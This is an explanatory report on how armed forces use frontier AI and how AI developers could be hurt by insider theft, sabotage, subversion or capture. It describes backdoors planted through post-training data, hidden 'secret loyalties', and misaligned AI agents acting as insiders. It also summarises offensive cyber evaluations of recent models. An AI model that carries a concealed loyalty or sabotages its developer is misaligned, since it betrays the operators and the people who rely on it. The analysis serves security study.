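# Military uses of advanced AI and the protection of AI developers against insider sabotage

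## What is a frontier AI developer, and what is insider sabotage?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. Their models write text and software, analyse documents and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Governments have become keen customers. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of advanced AI across the US military and intelligence agencies. It also directed those agencies to guard frontier models, and the data centres that run them, against foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

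A threat to such a company can come from inside it. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* describes an OpenAI engineer whom US prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Insiders can also do more serious harm than eavesdropping, including sabotage. Insider sabotage is deliberate damage by someone with authorised access to a developer's models, research or operations. What an insider could damage depends on how the company makes its models.

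### How a frontier model is made, and where its value lies

A model is a neural network made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A computer sets the weights automatically during training. It runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The weights that result from many repetitions determine what the model can do and how it behaves.

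The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to produce, divides the development of a model into six stages. In the first, workers gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a form the model can learn from. In the second, called pre-training, the model learns from this data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to a particular use.

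In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), or reward it for good answers and penalise it for bad ones (reinforcement learning). The answers may be judged by a person, or by a program that checks whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs. Developers alternate between tuning and testing until the model meets their specifications. Engineers then build the finished model into a larger system, with a chat window, filters that block harmful requests, and software that lets the model browse the web or use other tools.

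The next stage is release. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights. In a closed release, customers send requests to the developer's machines and never receive the weights. A developer can also use a model only inside the company, where outsiders know little about it. The sixth stage is monitoring the model and tuning it further in response to problems that arise in use.

From pre-training onwards, the weights are a developer's most concentrated asset. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of what that money buys ends up in files that can be copied. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the commercial value of a model's weights at potentially billions. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. The filters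 would not stop a thief from misusing it, because they are part of the system around the model and the thief has no reason to rebuild them.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better, such as which data to keep, which settings work, and which promising ideas failed. Some of this knowledge is in code and documents, and some is only in people's heads. It matters at every stage, and it arguably stays useful longer than a model's weights, because a rival who has it and enough chips can try to build next year's model instead of only having this year's.

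Chips are valuable because pre-training in particular cannot proceed without them, and the company also needs them after release to answer every request. Someone can stop a computing cluster, slow it down or divert it to another job, but cannot copy it onto a drive. Post-training is the most labour-intensive part of the process, and the staff who do it handle the data that shape the model's final behaviour. They can also resign and take what they know to a competitor.

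One complication is distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The technique works even on closed models because it needs only the teacher's outputs, so customers can copy some of what makes a model valuable however well the company protects its weights. But distillation alone cannot push past the best existing models, because the student needs a teacher that already exists.

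### Who counts as an insider

Many American organisations start from definitions published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation* counts as an insider anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. Including former insiders makes sense, because an engineer who left last month still knows the organisation's systems. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* also covers people who do harm unwittingly, as an employee might by opening the wrong attachment, so the term is broader than sabotage, which requires intent.

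For an AI developer, authorised access has to include access to decisions as well as machines. A contractor who cleans up training data is an insider, and so is a chief executive who never logs in to a server but can order someone else to. Insiders' motives also vary. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of tampering with AI models, lists foreign recruits, ideologues and people with a personal grievance. Foreign recruits blur the line between insider and outsider, because a state that cannot break in may find it easier to hire someone who already works there.

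CISA's definition refers to persons, so it leaves out AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues for counting them as insiders. A misaligned model is one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, and if a developer has given such a model accounts, tools and access to code, it is in much the same position as a disloyal employee. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that models used inside a company increase the damage a malicious human insider can do, and are themselves attractive targets for theft or sabotage. From here on, "insider" covers both people and agents.

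### Theft, sabotage, subversion and capture

These four acts are easy to confuse, and a defence against one may not work against another. All the examples use an invented developer called Halden.

**Theft.** A Halden researcher copies the weights of an unreleased model to a private drive and sells them to a foreign intelligence service. The theft is hard to notice because Halden still has its model, which works exactly as before. The company may find out from its access logs, if someone checks them, or from a rival's suspiciously good product a year later.

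**Sabotage.** A Halden engineer with a grudge alters the training software so that some of the chips return slightly wrong numbers. The training run finishes weeks late and the model performs worse than expected. Nobody has to benefit from sabotage, although a competitor might. The damage is usually noticeable, but people may not realize that somebody caused it, since large computing jobs also go wrong by accident.

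INSA's *Categories of Insider Threats*, a short guide from an American intelligence and security association, defines sabotage as the destruction of electronic or physical property with intent to harm one's own organisation or someone in it. That definition would exclude the Halden case, in which the engineer wasted several weeks but destroyed nothing. Banerjee and Aarne use "model sabotage" for attacks that degrade what a model can do. They think these are relatively easy to catch, because benchmarks reveal a drop in ability and because adding random noise to the weights sharply increases the model's error compared with the snapshots that developers routinely save. They consider attacks on the training machinery, like the one at Halden, quite plausible but outside their scope. This report uses "sabotage" in a broader sense that covers models, research and operations.

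**Subversion** means secretly changing a model so that it serves someone other than its rightful operators while it seems to work normally. For example, another Halden employee, recruited by a foreign intelligence service, slips a few hundred examples into the post-training data. The finished model writes sound code except when it recognises a particular defence ministry's files, in which case it leaves a small security hole. Halden's tests don't reveal this because none of them involves that ministry's files, and the foreign service benefits for as long as the ministry uses the model.

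The Halden example is a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that waits for a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne place backdoors between two other cases in how hard they are to expose. A crude political slant is easier to expose, since evaluators can keep asking the model about politics. A *secret loyalty* is harder. It is a hidden disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance a particular person's or state's interests. In its most sophisticated form it needs no trigger, because the model itself works out when and how to help. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models they were writing about lacked the awareness and agency for this, but that models might acquire both in the near future.

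Who can tamper with a model also depends on the stage of training. Outsiders can plant bad examples on public websites and hope that a pre-training run picks them up. Most post-training data are private, so tampering with them generally requires inside access. The US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether American computer-crime law covers an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

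**Capture** means gaining lasting control of a developer or its models outside the rules that are supposed to govern it, for the benefit of whoever ends up in control. A takeover that follows those rules is not capture, however bitter it is. For example, the night before Halden's board votes to dismiss the chief executive, engineers loyal to him move control of the weights and the cluster to accounts that only he can use. The board votes him out, but he stays in control. Capture can happen openly, as at Halden, or behind a dull-looking reorganisation. Either way, it is harder to reverse than to notice.

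Capture also fits awkwardly into the usual vocabulary of computer security, which covers confidentiality (information stays secret), integrity (it stays uncorrupted) and availability (systems keep running). Theft breaches confidentiality, subversion breaches integrity, and sabotage can breach integrity or availability. Capture may breach none of them, because the systems still obey their authorised user and the dispute is over who that user should be. Banerjee and Aarne partly address this by defining integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". If the definition covered only unauthorised modifications, a chief executive could approve a change that made a model loyal to him, and the model's integrity would formally be intact.

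### The argument for safeguards

The political scientist Arnold (2025) gives one published version of the case in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, which compares the leading AI companies to privately owned nuclear facilities. He wants government vetting of staff, security clearances and insider-threat programmes for the riskiest models. His main worry is Chinese espionage and sabotage. A fuller version of the argument, which also covers leaders, rests on five premises.

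1. **Frontier AI is militarily important, or will be.** This depends on what armed forces use frontier AI for today, in the Iran war and elsewhere, and on whether more capable AI could decide a conflict.
2. **Few companies can make it.** The cost of a leading model suggests as much, while distillation gives some reason for doubt. What counts is how long a leader could stay ahead, which is part of asking whether more capable AI could decide a conflict.
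3. **Insiders can damage it or redirect it.** *AI Security Priorities* ranks them among the most significant risks for the theft of weights. Two questions test the wider claim: what harm could an insider do to an AI developer, and what have insiders, human and AI, actually done?
4. **Defences against outsiders do not stop insiders.** *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, observes that insiders already hold legitimate access and so have no need of an elaborate intrusion. The test is which security measures do work against them.
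5. **Leaders may neglect the defences, or be the threat.** Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls. Whether this is a serious problem turns on why a developer with unstable leadership is hard to protect, and on what could stop a leader from capturing one.

If armed forces depend on technology that a handful of companies make, serious damage to one of those companies is a military problem. If insiders can do that damage, and defenses against outsiders don't stop them, the company needs security measures aimed at its own staff. And if the company's leaders might underfund those measures, or might be saboteurs themselves, someone outside the leadership must also oversee the measures.

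Someone who accepts everything except the premise about leaders can reasonably leave protection against insider sabotage to each company's security department, perhaps with government help. Arnold's proposal is closer to this position than to the full argument, because he would seat the companies' executives on the task force that decides which models need the strictest protection.

Even if all five premises hold, they also don't establish how much protection is justified. Vetting and surveillance slow research and drive some good people away. A system for catching disloyal employees can also catch an honest one who is trying to report a danger, so it matters whether a developer can tell a saboteur from a whistleblower. If government supervision is the answer to untrustworthy leaders, officials who control a frontier model are insiders too, which raises the question of whether the state should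 protect AI developers or control them.

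## What do armed forces use frontier AI for today?

Most public evidence about military use of frontier AI comes from the United States and concerns two products. The Maven Smart System is software for finding targets and planning strikes, partly on classified networks. GenAI.mil is a web portal where Pentagon staff use commercial models for unclassified work. An outage at GenAI.mil would inconvenience many people, but a wartime outage in Maven could be much worse, depending on what the language model inside it does.

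### How Maven turns data into a strike

Project Maven started in 2017 because American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early contractor but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took its place. The fullest public account of the resulting software is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Its evidence includes Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and interviews from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, so much of it came from people with an interest in the system's success.

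Maven first combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written documents, which arrive in formats that don't easily mix, on a single map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. Before Maven, analysts sometimes worked from printouts collected from several terminals. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, says that analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it.

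Computer-vision models then search the images for objects such as vehicles. These are specialised models, unlike the general-purpose ones that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. When a model finds a possible target, a yellow box appears around it on the screen, and an analyst can check whether the label is right.

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, says language models can take in thousands of those detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. Users can ask the system questions in ordinary English. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026) reports that the software can also search libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. One Palantir tool helps staff with the rules and paperwork for sharing intelligence with allies.

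Maven used Anthropic's Claude as its language model until the Pentagon began to replace Claude in 2026. Claude was the first frontier model on US classified networks, and military users reached it mainly through Palantir. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs [large language models]," Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune (2026). This part of Maven therefore depended on both Anthropic and Palantir.

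Once an analyst chooses a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, chooses one, gives the order and watches the result, all in the same program. A human therefore validates the target, decides whether to attack it and picks the weapon. It is less clear how carefully people do this at speed. In an interview for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target.

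The best public measure of Maven's benefit comes from exercises the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that about 20 people using Maven could match the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell of more than 2,000. Most of that gain probably predates the heavy use of language models, since Palantir only announced Claude's arrival on classified networks in November 2024. The only figure for the language models themselves comes from an anonymous official, who told Manson that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Nobody has published the measurements behind this figure.

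### The war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later gave a total of "13,000 targets in 38 days", or about 340 a day. This is consistent with Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), which reports that CSIS estimated 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled down.

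Month to month, use of Maven grew by 38 percent on unclassified networks and 89 percent on classified ones, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense. Peak daily use in tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, rose by 4,425 percent to about 20 billion. Breaking Defense puts a heavy individual user, such as a programmer, at up to 250,000 tokens a day. At that rate, the peak was equivalent to 80,000 heavy users, roughly CSIS's estimate of Maven's entire user base. Automated agents may explain some of this use, and token counts don't measure the quality of the output. The computing load still worried Stanley, who told a conference in May, "My biggest fear is, can we keep up?"

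Claude's role in the war is harder to establish. According to HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict*, Reuters first reported Claude's use, citing one source, and its precise function is classified. Soha's *Quân đội Mỹ sử dụng Claude AI trong chiến dịch Iran*, an article on a Vietnamese news site, summarises a more detailed account that anonymous sources gave the Washington Post. In that account, Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance before commanders decided. They also helped to assess the damage afterwards. This is plausible given what Maven can do, but the Pentagon has declined to give examples from the war.

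There is also some doubt about how much Maven raised the pace of bombing. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But HSToday compares the tempo to the opening hours of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison and the exercises both suggest that a very large staff could do something similar before Maven. Maven clearly saves labour, and it may matter most when a military needs to keep up such a pace for weeks with few people.

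The pace of the strikes did not settle the war either. O'Connor, citing Axios's sources, reports that by July the head of Central Command was telling Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Feldstein thinks that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. His criticism is fair, but it applies to the strategy, and a tool can be militarily important even when the strategy it serves is bad.

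### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh, a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, while Breaking Defense reports at least 175 deaths. The school stood next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. US officials have told several news outlets that American forces were involved, and press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its own investigation.

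The claim about AI is unproven. Outdated intelligence could explain the strike by itself, because an old record that listed the building as part of the base would also mislead a person using a paper map. No published evidence shows whether a language model, a computer-vision model or neither handled the target. People also misidentified targets before AI. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

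AI could still have made the mistake more likely by leaving less time for someone to notice it. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up that kind of error if it only copies existing procedures. He also says militaries rarely ask for features that would help prevent civilian deaths, so they don't get them.

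In November, Iran formally accused the United States of using Maven and Claude in its military operations, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026). The use of Maven is not in dispute. Iran is a party to the war, so its accusation is not evidence of what went wrong at Minab.

### GenAI.mil and the office work

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its generative AI portal, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and intended it for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon had also planned to offer Claude, but its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons ended that plan.

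All three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. The military's version of ChatGPT is for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, says the portal grew from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. The number of users doesn't measure how much they do with it.

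The evidence that AI saves time is weaker than the reported figures make it look. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, told a conference in November that an AI agent built by his own team had cut a cyber workflow at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. MeriTalk's report of his remarks mentions no independent measurement. He also said another of the team's tools had cut a reporting process for the football World Cup from 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Michael's example is a report to Congress that would take five hours to draft instead of 200, but he seems to have offered it as an illustration rather than a result.

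These claims of large savings are plausible to anyone who has used a chatbot to draft a long document. But a proper measurement would include the hours people spend checking the output and the harm caused by errors they miss, and none of these officials gave figures for either.

### The limits OpenAI sets

In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Later that month, the Italian newspaper Il Foglio reported in *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) that OpenAI had replaced Anthropic in Maven, America's main targeting system. If that is right, OpenAI's rules now apply to Maven's language model.

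OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published on 8 July, lists three restrictions in the company's contract with the Pentagon. The military may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company was still describing its limits in these terms in late November, and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

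The full principles, which OpenAI released with the July statement, are more permissive. They allow offensive operations and do not categorically rule out targeting, although a system that automates much of the targeting process requires "heightened scrutiny". Instead of approving every action, people can decide in advance what type of target a system may engage, where, for how long and under what constraints. On a plain reading, the principles could allow a weapon that picks its own targets within those limits, which is hard to reconcile with a flat ban on directing autonomous weapons.

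OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. The Pentagon writes much of that policy itself, so the clause would presumably forbid less if the Pentagon relaxed the requirement.

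To enforce the limits, OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, keeps staff with security clearances involved, and operates classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden uses. The company says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines, but it acknowledges in its principles that it may have a limited view of what the customer is doing in highly sensitive settings. The arrangement also gives some OpenAI employees continuing influence over a system that the military uses. This is useful if they are honest, but a dishonest employee could use that access for sabotage.

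### What the government's auditors found

Inside the Pentagon, safeguards have not kept up with adoption. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review on 14 October 2026. It surveyed 10 officials about 10 AI projects, out of more than 300 under development, that do such things as identify targets automatically and process surveillance. NPR's account, carried as KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, gives the main results:

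| What the officials reported | Number out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Their team had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's "responsible AI" tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment | 3 |

The six teams that identified risks had at least looked for them, so their projects are not necessarily the worrying ones. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken initial steps to follow the nonbinding tenets from a 2021 memo. Ten projects are too few to draw strong conclusions about the other 290 or so, and the published findings don't show how many of the ten involve frontier models.

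*Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, explains that engineers can test conventional software by tracing its rules, but cannot reliably predict how a large neural network will behave in every situation. Testing before deployment can therefore miss problems that only appear in use, so someone has to monitor the system after it is deployed.

The office responsible for this work, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in its strategy remained incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted the Government Accountability Office's recommendations to address the staffing and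 give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued that moving too slowly was a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment".

### China and Iran

Much less is public about other countries' armed forces. According to CNAS, China's People's Liberation Army has been looking to integrate language models across its command and intelligence systems. This doesn't establish whether Chinese commanders already use anything like Maven. The Chinese military is secretive, so they might use such a system even though there have been no public demonstrations of one.

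More detail is available about adversaries' use of American models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the Iranian regime had used its Claude models to track and target US Navy ships in the Middle East. Anthropic also described a China-linked operation that used Claude to track Uyghurs who had joined the Syrian army and to try to recruit them as spies. Other people with links to the Chinese state used Claude, along with Chinese AI systems, to monitor Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong practitioners and Catholic cardinals. Timothy Frudd relayed these findings in *The Epoch Times*, whose sister outlet NTD was among the targets. He does not say whether Claude gave Iran anything useful against the ships.

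Anthropic could detect Iran's reported use of Claude because the requests went through its own machines. It would have seen nothing if a government had been running stolen weights. This is a reason to think a hostile military would want a stolen copy even when it can already get some access as a customer.

### Which operations already depend on it

Most work on the GenAI.mil portal is support work, so an outage would be an administrative problem. If ChatGPT became unavailable, staff could switch to Gemini or Grok, or write their reports themselves and submit them late. A leak could still do harm. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, gave the example of a system that combines maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans to work out which units will soon struggle to fight. That assessment would be valuable to an enemy, even though no single document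 contained it.

Maven is different because commanders use it to fight and it is replacing the alternatives. More than 100,000 personnel now use it (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and its uses are spreading to logistics, readiness and budgeting (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system in the 2027 budget.

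The language model is only one part of Maven. If it failed, commanders would still have the map, the computer vision and the means to order a strike. If the anonymous official's figure is right, they would find targets at about a fifth of the current speed. They could probably tolerate that in a slow counter-terrorism campaign, but it would be a serious loss in the first week of a major war.

The difficulty of replacing Claude suggests how heavily the US military depends on it. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months, but the military reportedly kept using it during the Iran war because no substitute was ready. Michael admitted that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not simply switch to another model, because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work. Il Foglio reports that US officials have claimed Claude's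 safeguards endangered the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. If that is true, the military was already using the model in operations where a refusal could put soldiers at risk.

The Pentagon had months to switch models, and the old one kept working in the meantime. Sabotage would not allow such an orderly switch. Michael has promised never to rely on a single model again, and a second supplier would help if the first one went down. It would help much less against subversion, because commanders have no reason to switch away from a model that seems to be working. A targeting cell of 20 people working through hundreds of targets a day is far less likely than a cell of 2,000 to notice that some of the model's recommendations have become slightly odd.

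## Could more capable AI decide a conflict?

In Iran, Maven let American forces do something they could already do, but faster and with fewer people. To decide a conflict, AI would have to let one side do something its enemy could not match or survive, such as shutting down all the enemy's air defences on the first night or destroying its nuclear weapons before it could launch them. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage. Better models might produce one in several ways. The public evidence is thin for most of them, but testers have measured how well successive models can attack computer networks.

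### Attacks on computer networks

Armed forces depend on networked computers to run radars, move supplies and pass on orders. An intruder attacking a network has to find a software flaw, write an exploit (code that uses the flaw), and move from machine to machine until they reach their target. Few people can do this well. A model that could do it alone could work on thousands of targets at once. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, the RAND analyst Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine an AI company with the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He thought this could significantly disrupt the balance between attackers and defenders.

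The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test how close models were to doing such work alone. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete every step, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI later tested a newer version of the model and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system.

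| Model | Complete attacks on The Last Ones | Complete attacks on Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports an earlier count of two out of ten for GPT-5.5. The rise from no complete attacks to three was more gradual than these counts suggest, because Opus 4.6 already completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and the models' performance was still improving at that limit.

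The Last Ones was an easy target, though. The models started with access to the network, which had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alarm did not count against them. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

AISI's newest simulation, Zero Energy, is much harder. The simulated company does sensitive commercial research, so it is a rough stand-in for an AI developer. Its network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that looks for attacks on individual machines. AISI did not deliberately build an attack path into it. A model starts with a network connection but no password, and has to gain administrative control of the research section.

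AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, an agency report in The Straits Times, gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, possibly its fastest run. AISI had spent five months building the network, and the two Astra models beat it the first time AISI used it.

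### What the simulations leave out

Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody watching it. A real security team might notice and cut off an intruder that spends 15 hours trying things out. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, as well as a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, which didn't work properly in the simulation. The machines lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the network's router let the models appear to be inside the network and skip the outer machines they were supposed to break into first. That mistake probably inflated the models' results more than the missing updates did, because it removed an entire stage of the attack.

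Real networks can also be easier targets, because they have old equipment that nobody maintains and users who click on malicious links. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves, but he sees no evidence that they could evade a capable security team. AISI regards its own results as a minimum, since a larger budget or a human helper could improve them.

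OpenAI has also tested its models on real software. In September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity, and write working exploits for them, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
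- The model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. In a separate trial with experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also found a way to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

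An outside test suggests more modest abilities. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Neither solved any in the hardest group, and Astra never succeeded against a fully hardened target. Astra also solved a larger share of the "hard" challenges than of the "medium" ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty are only approximate. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November and also rated Critical, ran its own code in 53.5 percent of attempts on a test of recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The 15 hardest challenges in the outside evaluation remained unsolved, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

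"Critical" therefore means that a model can break into many well-protected systems, though perhaps not the best-protected ones. An enemy's most important military networks are presumably among the best protected, and some are not connected to the internet. An attacker may need an insider to reach those.

A successful intrusion also has to come when a military can use it. A cyberattack that blinds a radar for one night helps only a force whose aircraft are ready that night. Exploits stop working when the victim patches its software, and defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first. These limits make cyberattacks more useful for starting a war than for finishing it, and they may still matter a great deal in the first days, when a country is trying to get its forces into position.

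### Intelligence and planning

A military that finds its enemy's forces first can attack them before they move. Better models could help by connecting clues that no analyst would think to put together, such as a fuel delivery, a change in radio traffic and a blurred satellite image. The best public evidence for this is Maven's record in exercises and in Iran, although most of the measured gain probably came before language models were heavily used.

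Software still cannot find something that no sensor has picked up. An enemy can also plant false clues, and a faster system may act on them sooner. AI systems are also limited by the data they can access. CNAS points out that organisations restrict this access, and that pressure to relax the restrictions grows as the systems improve. Wider access would improve the analysis but also give a subverted model more data to steal or distort.

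Planning faster than the enemy is valuable because plans go out of date. If one headquarters can produce a workable plan in an hour and its opponent needs a day, the opponent will keep responding to a situation that no longer exists. But someone has to carry out the plan, and AI planning doesn't make fuel, ammunition and aircraft move any faster. American commanders in Iran were running out of listed targets by July, so faster planning would have helped them little. People also have to approve the plans, and CNAS expects trust to replace ability as the main limit on what armed forces let AI do. Commanders lose much of the speed if they check every recommendation, so to keep it they have to rely on the model's integrity.

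### Autonomous weapons and weapons research

A drone that can recognise and attack a target by itself does not need a radio link, so jamming won't stop it. One person could also launch far more drones than they could steer. This would favour a side with plenty of cheap drones and few trained pilots. Scharre (2026), a defence analyst, argues that affordable drones and AI are already helping smaller states and armed groups fight more effectively than their size would suggest, and that the war with Iran was America's first experience of this.

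A lead in frontier models may matter less in drone warfare than in cyber operations. The largest models need far more computing power than a small drone can carry, so drones have to use smaller, specialised models that many countries can build. Factories, batteries and explosives also limit the number of drones. Trusting automated weapons is another long-standing problem. CNAS recounts that American Patriot air-defence systems shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, killing three people. Those systems ran conventional software, which is easier to test than advanced AI.

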